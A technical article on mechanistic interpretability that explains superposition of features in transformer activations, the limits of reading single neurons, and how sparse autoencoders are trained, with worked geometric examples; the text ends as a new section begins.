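# Separating superposed features in transformers with sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition

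## Transformers, features and superposition

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, down to the individual calculations. Much of it concerns transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models. A transformer's weights are numbers that stay fixed after training. It uses them to compute activations, which are intermediate results that depend on the input text.

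Researchers can seldom match a single activation in a language model to one property of the text. The models seem to represent many more properties than they have activations, so the properties overlap, which is called superposition. Researchers try to separate them with two methods. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one text. It is an open question whether parameter decomposition should replace sparse autoencoders, serve as a first step before them, or be used alongside them.

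### What a transformer layer does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers stored as one row of a large table. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every possible next token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

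In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, for example, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with four layers, a stream of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. It has about 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embedding tables.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the stream's final value as a plain sum:

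final vector = embedding + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLP layers

The two main parts of a transformer layer, attention heads and MLP layers, add their outputs to the residual stream. Because the unembedding that turns this sum into token scores is linear, each term contributes directly to the scores. A normalisation step rescales each part's input from the stream, but if the scale is fixed, we can merge this step into the neighbouring weights.

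*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes consequences of this sum. Information stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative. The stream's individual entries also have no special status, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would give a model with identical behaviour. If anything in the stream carries meaning, it is a direction, which is a pattern across all the entries. The dot product of the stream with a direction (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how much of the pattern is present.

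An attention head moves information between positions. At the current token, it computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted blend of information from those positions to the current stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the token "bridge" in a text that has already mentioned "Golden Gate". A head can carry information from the earlier words to "bridge", so that the stream there comes to represent the Golden Gate Bridge specifically. The head's query-key matrix determines how much weight each position gets, and its output-value matrix determines what information the head moves from that position and how it enters the stream. Each layer of the small model has six heads, which work independently, and their outputs are summed.

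An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the small model. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own read direction and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The neuron then adds its own write direction to the stream, scaled by the function's output.

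Without the nonlinearity, a neuron would be a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind of linear map, which reads one direction and writes one direction. For example, if the stream had only two entries, the read direction could be (1, 2) and the write direction (3, 1). The matrix would then have the rows (3, 6) and (1, 2), since each of its entries is an entry of the write direction times an entry of the read direction. For the input (2, 1), the dot product with the read direction is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (3, 1) = (12, 4). For any multiple of (2, −1), the dot product is zero and so is the output.

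Every weight matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed. In the small model, a head's output-value matrix is 768 by 768, but everything passes through a bottleneck of 128 numbers, so 128 rank-one pieces are enough. A matrix can be split into such pieces in more than one way. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix is the sum of one piece that reads and writes (1, 0) and another that reads and writes (0, 1). It is also the sum of two pieces that read and write along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1), each scaled by a half. The matrix alone doesn't determine which split to use, so a method that decomposes weights needs a further criterion for choosing one.

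### Features as directions

In most of this work, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. A more precise definition has been hard to find. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes anything a model has learned that nobody understands yet. The third counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote the paper with this third definition in mind, but conceded that it was slightly circular.

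The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that connects features to activations. An activation vector h is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature on that input:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Here f₁ is the value of the first feature, such as how strongly the text concerns dogs, and w₁ is its direction. The values may depend on the text in complicated ways, but the vector must be a linear function of the values. Word embeddings gave an early sign of this structure, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen". We might also expect features to be stored linearly because a neuron begins with a dot product, which lets the next layer compute a feature's value in a single step.

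*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing a feature linearly from reading it linearly. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1). The dot product of the activation with (1, −1) gives exactly the value of "cat", and the dot product with (0, 1) gives exactly the value of "happy". Each feature's reading direction differs from its storage direction. To read both features perfectly, each reading direction only needs to have the right scale and be at right angles to the other feature's storage direction.

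*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak one, in which some features are. The strong version has known counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent days of the week and months of the year as points on circles, and several models represent numbers in addition problems as points on spirals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well enough to be useful.

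Whether a model appears to represent something linearly can also depend on which feature a researcher tests. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, reading directions fitted to labelled examples, distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 per cent accuracy. The model did represent the board linearly, but by whether each piece belonged to the current player or the opponent rather than by its colour.

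Good evidence supports the weak version, including some from interventions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When they fixed the direction's strength at ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying it was the bridge. Superposition requires only that the weak version hold for the features under discussion.

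### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than 768 features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a false signal, called interference, from others. Superposition means representing more recoverable features than there are dimensions, which causes this interference.

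We have reason to expect crowding in the residual stream. Elhage and Nanda (2021) note that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about a hundred neurons for every dimension of the stream, and all of these neurons pass their outputs to later layers through it.

The account in its present form comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper acknowledges earlier speculation about the idea, as well as closely related ideas in neuroscience and in compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It added a demonstration in networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned offset. The columns of W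 are the feature directions. The data are synthetic, so the experimenters control how often each feature is zero and how much each one matters to the training loss.

They trained one network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. With each feature absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which revisits the model with equally important features, describes an intermediate phase in which directions already overlap but some features are still not represented.

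Features can overlap with little interference if they are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two on-off features are stored as a single number, the first feature minus the second. A ReLU on the number recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel and the number is zero.

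If each feature is on independently in one text out of twenty, both are on in one out of four hundred, and the expected squared error over the two is 2/400, or 0.005. Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing "off" for the second gives an error of 0.05, ten times as much. The advantage of storing both disappears once each feature is on half the time. It also depends on the nonlinearity, because the best purely linear reading explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

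The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so a high-dimensional space can hold many features with only a little overlap between any two. The toy networks could compute with overlapping features as well as store them. For example, one with 40 hidden neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse inputs. Weights, like activations, can therefore serve several purposes at once.

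It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which results from their toy networks would generalise. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* treats superposition as a working hypothesis and compares it to the caloric theory of heat, which was useful but turned out to be wrong.

### Two ways to take a model apart

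The activation strategy leaves the features superposed and looks for their directions after the model is trained. Researchers record activation vectors over many texts, usually from the residual stream. They then search for a set of directions, many more than there are dimensions, such that each recorded vector is close to a sum of a few of them. A sparse autoencoder, a network with one wide hidden layer, learns such a set, called its dictionary. Each hidden unit, or latent, is a candidate feature. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so it does not measure how many features the model has. Elhage and colleagues had listed this search as one of three ways to address superposition. The other two were to train models without superposition and to change the model just enough to make the search easier.

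In the weight strategy, Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents. There may be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, because weights that act on overlapping features may contain that many distinct operations. They look for a split in which, on any given input, a few subcomponents are enough to produce the output and removing any combination of the others makes no difference. They argue for starting from the weights because the weights and nonlinearities carry out the computation. Methods that fit simpler functions to the activations describe the model in terms of parts it does not contain, which makes it hard to predict what an edit to the weights will do.

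### Four claims to keep apart

Each strategy produces a list of directions or pieces, often with persuasive labels, and it is easy to read more into the list than the evidence supports. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. In their account, each level requires different evidence, and a claim at one level does not necessarily imply those below it. Merging the lowest two levels and the highest two leaves four kinds of claim, which are enough to compare the strategies.

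*Readability* is the claim that a stated kind of decoder can recover a feature's value from the activation to within a stated error. Probes on labelled examples test this directly. The claim is modest, because even suitable untrained random networks make a simple function such as "both of these inputs are on" approximately readable for every pair of sparse inputs. A successful probe may therefore have found something the model never uses. A failed linear probe is also inconclusive, as the example of two features stored in one number shows.

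*Identity* is the claim that the learned direction is the one along which the model stores the feature, up to sign and scale. In the "cat" and "happy" example, both features were perfectly readable along directions that stored neither, so readability does not establish identity. Testing identity directly requires knowing the model's true directions, which nobody knows for a large language model.

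*Substitution* tests whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour. Researchers replace the activations or weights with their reconstruction, run the model, and check whether its predictions stay the same. They can measure this on any model, which is partly why they report it so often. A good score applies only to the texts they tried and gives little evidence about why the outputs agree.

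*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the claim that the description matches the computation the model performs. A printed table of sums gives the same answers as an adding machine for every sum it lists, but nothing in it corresponds to carrying a digit. Testing mechanistic faithfulness requires interventions. Changing a piece should alter behaviour through the pathway the description specifies, and the description should predict the results of changes and inputs that were not used to fit it. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment provided part of this evidence by showing that the direction affects what the model writes. It did not show which later weights respond to the direction or what they compute.

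## Why single neurons are unreliable to read

Treating each neuron as one feature would be simpler than using sparse autoencoders or parameter decomposition. A researcher would collect the texts on which a neuron is most active and label the neuron with what they have in common. This works for some neurons, but many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, so any single label describes only part of what they do.

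Neurons can be polysemantic because the features are rotated relative to the neurons or because the features overlap. Rotation is harmless once a researcher finds the right directions, but overlap causes interference whichever directions the researcher chooses.

### Rotation and overlap

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "French" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts "French" along (0.71, 0.71) and "dog" along (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to both features. The two directions are still at right angles, so the dot product of the activations with either one still gives the value of that feature alone. Reversing the rotation restores the original layer.

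For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions rather than by how the neurons respond. Each feature must be recoverable, and its direction must have a nonzero dot product with that of at least one other feature. The rotated pair fails the second condition because its directions are orthogonal, even though its neurons look polysemantic.

If the same layer also has to represent "question", three directions must fit in one plane. They can't all be at right angles to each other, so some of them overlap whichever axes we choose.

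Neurons can also become polysemantic in a layer with at least as many dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues describe toy models where this happens because the random starting weights push several features towards the same neuron. Training that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. The number of polysemantic neurons is therefore weak evidence of how crowded a layer is with features.

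### Where neurons have a special status

Rotation is a much more likely cause of this unreliability in some parts of a transformer than in others. Rotating the residual stream need not change the model's behaviour, so apart from quirks of the optimiser, little in training pushes features to line up with the stream's individual entries. This is usually described as the stream having no privileged basis.

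MLP neurons differ from entries of the residual stream because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons with inputs 1 and −1. A ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes. This creates some pressure for features to line up with neurons, but they don't have to. So a single MLP neuron is a reasonable first guess at a feature, unlike a single entry of the residual stream, but the guess still needs testing.

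Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured the difference in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model openings such as "The parents" and looked for the units that make it prefer "are" to "is". They ranked the units by estimated effect, set all but the highest-ranked to their average values, and measured how much of the preference remained. Preserving the preference took about a hundredth as many units when the units were neuron activations as when they were entries of the MLP layer's output, which the layer adds to the residual stream. They attribute this to the privileged basis, but the output also has fewer entries than the layer has neurons, so some of the gap may come from features being crowded into fewer entries.

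### Signal and cross-talk

Let a layer with m dimensions represent d features, so that its activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d, as before. To read feature i, take the dot product of h with some reading direction v:

v·h = (v·wᵢ) fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (v·wⱼ) fⱼ

The first term is the signal. The rest is cross-talk, which is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not at right angles to v. Reading a single neuron is the special case where v is one at that neuron and zero elsewhere. In the rotated example, the first neuron's activation is 0.71 times "French" minus 0.71 times "dog". Reading along the direction of "French" instead removes the cross-talk.

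When there are more features (d) than dimensions (m), no set of reading directions can read every feature without interference from the others. Perfect reading would require the table of all the products v·w to have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Such a table has rank d, but the vectors have only m dimensions, so the table's rank can be at most m, which is less than d.

### How much overlap is unavoidable

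A short argument gives the minimum overlap. Suppose every feature direction has length one, and put all their dot products with one another into a d-by-d table. The diagonal entries are all one, so they add up to d, which is also the sum of the table's eigenvalues. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when all m are equal to d/m. That minimum is d²/m. Subtracting the d ones on the diagonal leaves

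total squared overlap ≥ d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

where the total counts each pair of directions twice.

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3 / 2 = 7.5. The pentagon that appeared in the toy networks meets it exactly. Each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with a dot product of 0.309, and two more at 144 degrees, with a dot product of −0.809. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each direction contributes 2 × (0.095 + 0.655) = 1.5, and the total for all five is 7.5.

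In a wide layer, the overlap can be spread thinly. If 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions overlap as little as the bound allows, their squared overlaps total 69,120, or 9 per direction. Each direction's 9 is spread across 7,679 others, so a typical dot product is only about 0.03. If all the features varied at once, the cross-talk in each reading would have nine times the variance of the signal. But if each feature is independently on one time in a thousand, with a value of one, the cross-talk has a standard deviation of just under 0.1, compared with a signal of 1.

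A ReLU with a suitable threshold can remove most cross-talk of that size, but a purely linear readout can't, even when features are rarely active. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the best linear readout explains on average only a fraction m/d of their variance, which is two fifths for the pentagon.

The same rule gives the limit of one half for the two on-off features that share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If the features are independent and equally common, h has twice the variance of f₁, and its covariance with f₁ equals the variance of f₁. The variance cancels in the squared correlation, leaving one half regardless of how often the features are on. If each feature is on with probability p, the ReLU readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is about 95 per cent when p = 0.05 and 99.9 per cent when p = 0.001.

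Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved a general version for a close relative of the toy networks. With a linear readout, a network with m hidden dimensions can reduce its error below that of always guessing zero by an amount at most proportional to p × m. Orthogonal directions already achieve this limit, so overlapping them doesn't reduce the error further. When the readout cubes its result and the features are numerous and rare enough, the best reduction grows like p × m³. Cubing leaves a signal of 1 unchanged but shrinks cross-talk of 0.1 to 0.001.

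### Three directions in a plane

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show both how a nonlinear readout succeeds and how it fails. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair has a dot product of −½. The total squared overlap is 6 × ¼ = 1.5, which again meets the bound. Both coordinates are polysemantic because the first equals f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ and the second equals 0.87(f₂ − f₃). We assume that feature values are never negative, and we read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU.

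If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. The reading is exact, and it would be exact for any other value or for either of the other features.

If all three features are active with value 1, their directions cancel and h = (0, 0). The readout then shows no active features. No other decoder could do better, because a text with none of the features produces the same vector.

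The readout is also wrong in the cases in between. With the first two features at 1 and the third at 0, it gives ½, ½ and 0, which are the right features at half their strength. With values of 3, 2 and 2, it gives 1, 0 and 0, as if only the first feature were present. Adding the same amount to all three features doesn't change h, so that amount can't be recovered from h.

When two features are active, a more sophisticated method than a ReLU readout can still recover their values. If the values are 1, 1 and 0, the vector h is consistent with every combination of the form (1 + c, 1 + c, c), where c is zero or more. A decoder that searches for the combination with the smallest total finds c = 0 and recovers the values exactly. This method, called sparse optimisation, solves a small problem for each input, whereas a ReLU readout computes a fixed formula.

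### How wide a layer must be

The advantage of sparse optimisation grows with the number of features active at once, k. Compressed sensing results that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others published in 2006 imply that a layer needs a width of only about k × log(d/k) for sparse optimisation to recover any k active features out of d exactly, provided the features have suitable directions, such as random ones.

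Garg and colleagues proved that if a single linear readout must work on every combination of k features, the width has to grow almost as the square of k. If every pair of directions overlaps by at most μ, then k active features can produce cross-talk of up to k × μ, so keeping the cross-talk below a fixed tolerance requires μ to shrink like 1/k. Overlaps between random directions shrink only as the inverse square root of the width, so a width that grows like k² times the logarithm of d is enough.

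Proving that no cleverer arrangement avoids this was harder. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. A counting argument then finds one feature with so many interfering partners that k of them push its reading in the same direction, and their combined cross-talk exceeds the tolerance. Adding a threshold and a ReLU to the readout lowers the required width by at most a constant factor. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so a linear readout with a cutoff can separate anything the ReLU can. The ReLU did better in the earlier examples only because those examples tolerated errors on rare combinations.

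Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate example figures for the two results in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. For a million features with a hundred active at once, sparse optimisation needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 is between these figures. The calculation sets the unknown constants in the formulas to one, so the figures are a guide to scaling and don't establish what a particular model can hold.

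The square also comes from requiring the readout to succeed on every combination. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) required only that, with random directions, it succeed with high probability on any one given set of active features. Cross-talk from k features then partly cancels and grows like the square root of k, so a width proportional to k × log d is enough. Vompa's formula, which includes the constants, gives about 15,300 dimensions for a million features with a hundred active, an error of at most 0.5 and a one per cent chance of failure, when there is no other noise. This figure is conservative, but 4,096 dimensions is well below it. The weaker guarantee also does not identify which combinations fail. Vompa points out that a model may need to represent unusual ones, such as Christmas in July, for which familiar co-occurrences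 are no help.

All these results assume that the decoder knows the feature directions. They also describe what a well-designed layer could hold, so evidence about what training produces has to come from trained models.

### Neurons in trained language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) made one of the first systematic searches for superposition in language models. They studied more than a hundred labelled features in seven Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to a few neurons. Restricting a probe to one neuron identifies the neuron that best predicts a feature.

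"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, it found many neurons that responded to the compound but not to either word without the other. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Yet the summed activations of three neurons that responded to "social security" separated that phrase almost perfectly from all the other text observed.

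Two-word phrases suit this arrangement because only one of them can end at any given token. This resembles the example of three directions in a plane, where the readout makes no errors when only one feature is active. The researchers also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers. In toy models, this pattern suppresses small cross-talk.

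Features that describe a whole passage behaved differently. Some neurons were active almost only in French text, and another responded to the word "return" only in code written in Go. Fixing a French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons compared with the smaller model's 12,000, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2 per cent. The larger model may have spread the job over more neurons or may have other ways of recognising French, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

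The researchers said they had not proved that any neuron was monosemantic (responding to only one feature). A neuron may also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample, and the examples that activate it most strongly can be misleading. When they ran the "prime factors" neuron on 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A label based on those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron responds to. Another neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 accuracy score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

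A sparse probe is also poor at distinguishing superposition from composition. If it needs several neurons to detect athletes, each neuron might be polysemantic (superposition), or each might respond to one sport (composition). The "social security" result is also consistent with orthogonal features that are rotated relative to the neurons, since a weighted sum of neurons would recover those just as well. The argument that features overlap depends on there being many more common phrases than neurons in a layer, which is presumably true. The study tested 21 phrases, all in one family of models.

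More recent work suggests that neurons are more useful for explaining a model's behaviour than previously thought. Using a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama's choice of verb almost completely, and that about as many sparse autoencoder latents were needed. They also asked the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Rescaling one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in more than half of cases. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar findings for arithmetic, where small sets of neurons detect whether a number lies in a certain range.

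These results show that a few neurons can account for a behaviour, but each of those neurons may still be polysemantic. The verb experiment used four sentence templates, in which most of the features that a neuron might respond to never occur. Features with a value of zero add nothing to the cross-talk term, so a neuron with many meanings can act as if it had only one.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer of the model. The neurons in most current models multiply two dot products and can be negative or positive, so they counted each neuron as two units, one for each sign. They then measured how distinguishable the texts that activate one unit are from those that activate others. On their strongest activations alone, neurons scored about as well as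 transcoder latents. When the sample covered the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the latents' did, and a neuron's weaker activations formed several coherent clusters. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations may therefore be wrong for the rest.

They also repeated the compound-word test with 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neuron for each phrase separated texts with and without it very well (average AUC 0.988 out of 1). But the text that activated that neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. With transcoder latents, the top text contained the phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases. Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLP layers into "experts", reached 20.1 per cent with neurons alone.

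Surprisingly, around half of all transcoder activity in the later layers of the models studied came from latents whose reading and writing directions closely matched those of a single neuron. Part of what a learned dictionary finds in late layers was therefore already visible in the neurons. Such latents were much rarer in early layers, which agrees with earlier signs that superposition is heaviest near the start of a model.

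### What remains unproven

We hardly need an experiment to show superposition in token embeddings. The small model from the previous section stores 50,277 tokens as directions in 768 dimensions, and a decoder can identify each token as long as no two rows of the embedding table are identical. But this is the easiest case, because exactly one of these features is active at each position.

The stronger claim is that dozens or hundreds of abstract features share the residual stream at the same time. To establish this for a layer, researchers would need a list of more features than the layer has dimensions, a direction for each, and a decoder that recovers them all to a stated accuracy. In toy networks, researchers know the features and directions by construction. In a language model, they have to guess the features and then estimate the directions. They know neither how many features there are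 nor how many are active at once, so they can't say whether 4,096 dimensions are scarce or plentiful.

It is also unclear how the model reads its features. A neuron in the next layer starts from one or two dot products, which suggests that the model reads features linearly and tolerates some error. But Vompa notes that transformers can in principle run the step-by-step algorithms used in sparse optimisation, spread over several layers. This is much weaker than evidence that any model does so. If one did, it could pack its features too densely to be separated by any method that reads each feature with a single dot product.

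## How a sparse autoencoder takes apart the residual stream

A sparse autoencoder detects each candidate feature, or latent, with a dot product and a simple nonlinear rule, so it can work well only if the model's features are far enough apart for this method to distinguish them. Its directions start out random, and training has to find useful ones from a large sample of unlabeled activation vectors. Researchers then infer what each latent might represent from the texts that activate it.

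### Collecting the activations

Researchers choose a layer, run the model on a large body of text, and record the residual stream at each token position. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a layer five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They reasoned that a layer near the end should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. Their texts were only 64 tokens long, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

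The vectors usually need rescaling, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) divided all the vectors from a layer by one fixed number, which was later absorbed into the trained weights. A few vectors are also extremely long, especially at the first token of a text, and would dominate the squared error. The Qwen team filtered these out when training the *Qwen-Scope* (2026) dictionaries. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections leave out start, end and padding tokens. These dictionaries may therefore do badly on the excluded tokens.

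### From a vector to a few latents and back

Write x for one recorded vector with m entries, and n for the number of latents. The encoder turns x into a list z of n latent values, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the direction that one latent reads, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. The offset b_dec is a learned centre for the activations, and b_enc controls how large a dot product must be before a latent becomes active. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the stream has 2,304 entries and the dictionary has 16,384 latents, so the encoder and decoder for one layer together contain about 75 million learned numbers.

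The original training loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a constant λ. Since a ReLU never outputs negative numbers, the only way to reduce the sum is to make latents smaller or inactive. Researchers use the L1 penalty because they want to limit L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient for training.

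Halving every latent value and doubling the length of every decoder column halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the latents any sparser. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows earlier work in preventing this by fixing the length of every decoder column at one.

The dictionary has to be wider than the stream because the stream may contain more features than it has dimensions. Principal component analysis and similar methods return at most one component per dimension, which would then be too few to give each feature its own component. A wider dictionary also makes sparsity possible. If the dictionary had only as many independent directions as the stream has dimensions, there would be only one way to write a given vector as a combination of them, and it would usually need nearly all of them.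 A wider dictionary allows many combinations, and the sparsity penalty favours those with few active latents.

We can't use reconstruction quality to decide how wide the dictionary should be, because a dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly and still have no structure worth studying. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could do this with one active latent per input, by having a direction for every possible vector.

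### Three directions again

The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows what this encoder can and can't do. Suppose the autoencoder has learned the true directions, w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), and uses them as both encoder rows and decoder columns, with no offsets.

The encoder is then the same ReLU readout as before, so it reads a feature correctly when no other feature is active. If the first feature has value 2, the latent values are 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns 2w₁ = (2, 0), which equals the input.

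If the first two features both have value 1, the input is w₁ + w₂ = (0.5, 0.87). The encoder again computes 0.5 for both, so the decoder returns only half the input, (0.25, 0.43).

No other encoder would get every case right. The first feature's reading direction e must satisfy e·w₁ = 1, with no offset, to read the feature correctly at any strength when it occurs alone. It must also satisfy e·w₂ = 0 and e·w₃ = 0 to read the feature correctly alongside either of the others. But w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 0, so these last two conditions would make e·w₁ zero, not 1. The encoder can at best be accurate for the combinations that occur most often.

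Orthogonal matching pursuit, a step-by-step method, can do better. It picks the direction that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, picks the direction that best fits the remainder, and refits all the chosen values together. If it picks the direction with the largest positive dot product each time and breaks the tie here by starting with w₁, it first subtracts 0.5w₁, leaving (0, 0.87). The best match is now w₂, and refitting both values gives exactly 1 and 1.

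*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites several studies in which replacing a trained encoder with a method of this kind improved the reconstruction. But *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) notes that choosing latents one after another has not made them better at detecting known concepts, and that it needs a separate pass for every active latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also argue for keeping the encoder simple, because the model's own next layer may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative search can find. As Shi and colleagues note, they leave open whether experiments would support this argument.

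### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty makes latent values too small even when features don't overlap. Suppose a single latent's direction matches the input perfectly. If the true strength is a and the latent's value is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. With a = 2 and λ = 0.2, the slope of the loss is −2(2 − z) + 0.2, which is zero at z = 1.9. The loss there is 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39, compared with 0.40 at the correct value of 2.

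In general, the best value is a − λ/2, or zero if a is less than λ/2. This bias is called shrinkage. Every active latent loses the same amount, λ/2, so weak ones lose a larger share. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 0.2 gets a value of 0.1.

Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained autoencoders by fixing the decoder and each input's set of active latents, then searching for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. For L1-trained autoencoders, these values were higher on average than the encoder's. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the test and found that the values rose by nearly a quarter, which closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap. Latent values from an L1-trained autoencoder are therefore unreliable for comparing the strengths of features.

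λ needs retuning for each model because the amount the formula subtracts, λ/2, is in the same units as the activations. A penalty that suits small activations therefore has little effect on large ones. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which still uses the L1 penalty, needed λ values of 300 and 700 for GPT-oss 20B, whose activations are about 34 times as large as those of the first models it studied.

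### Separating presence from strength

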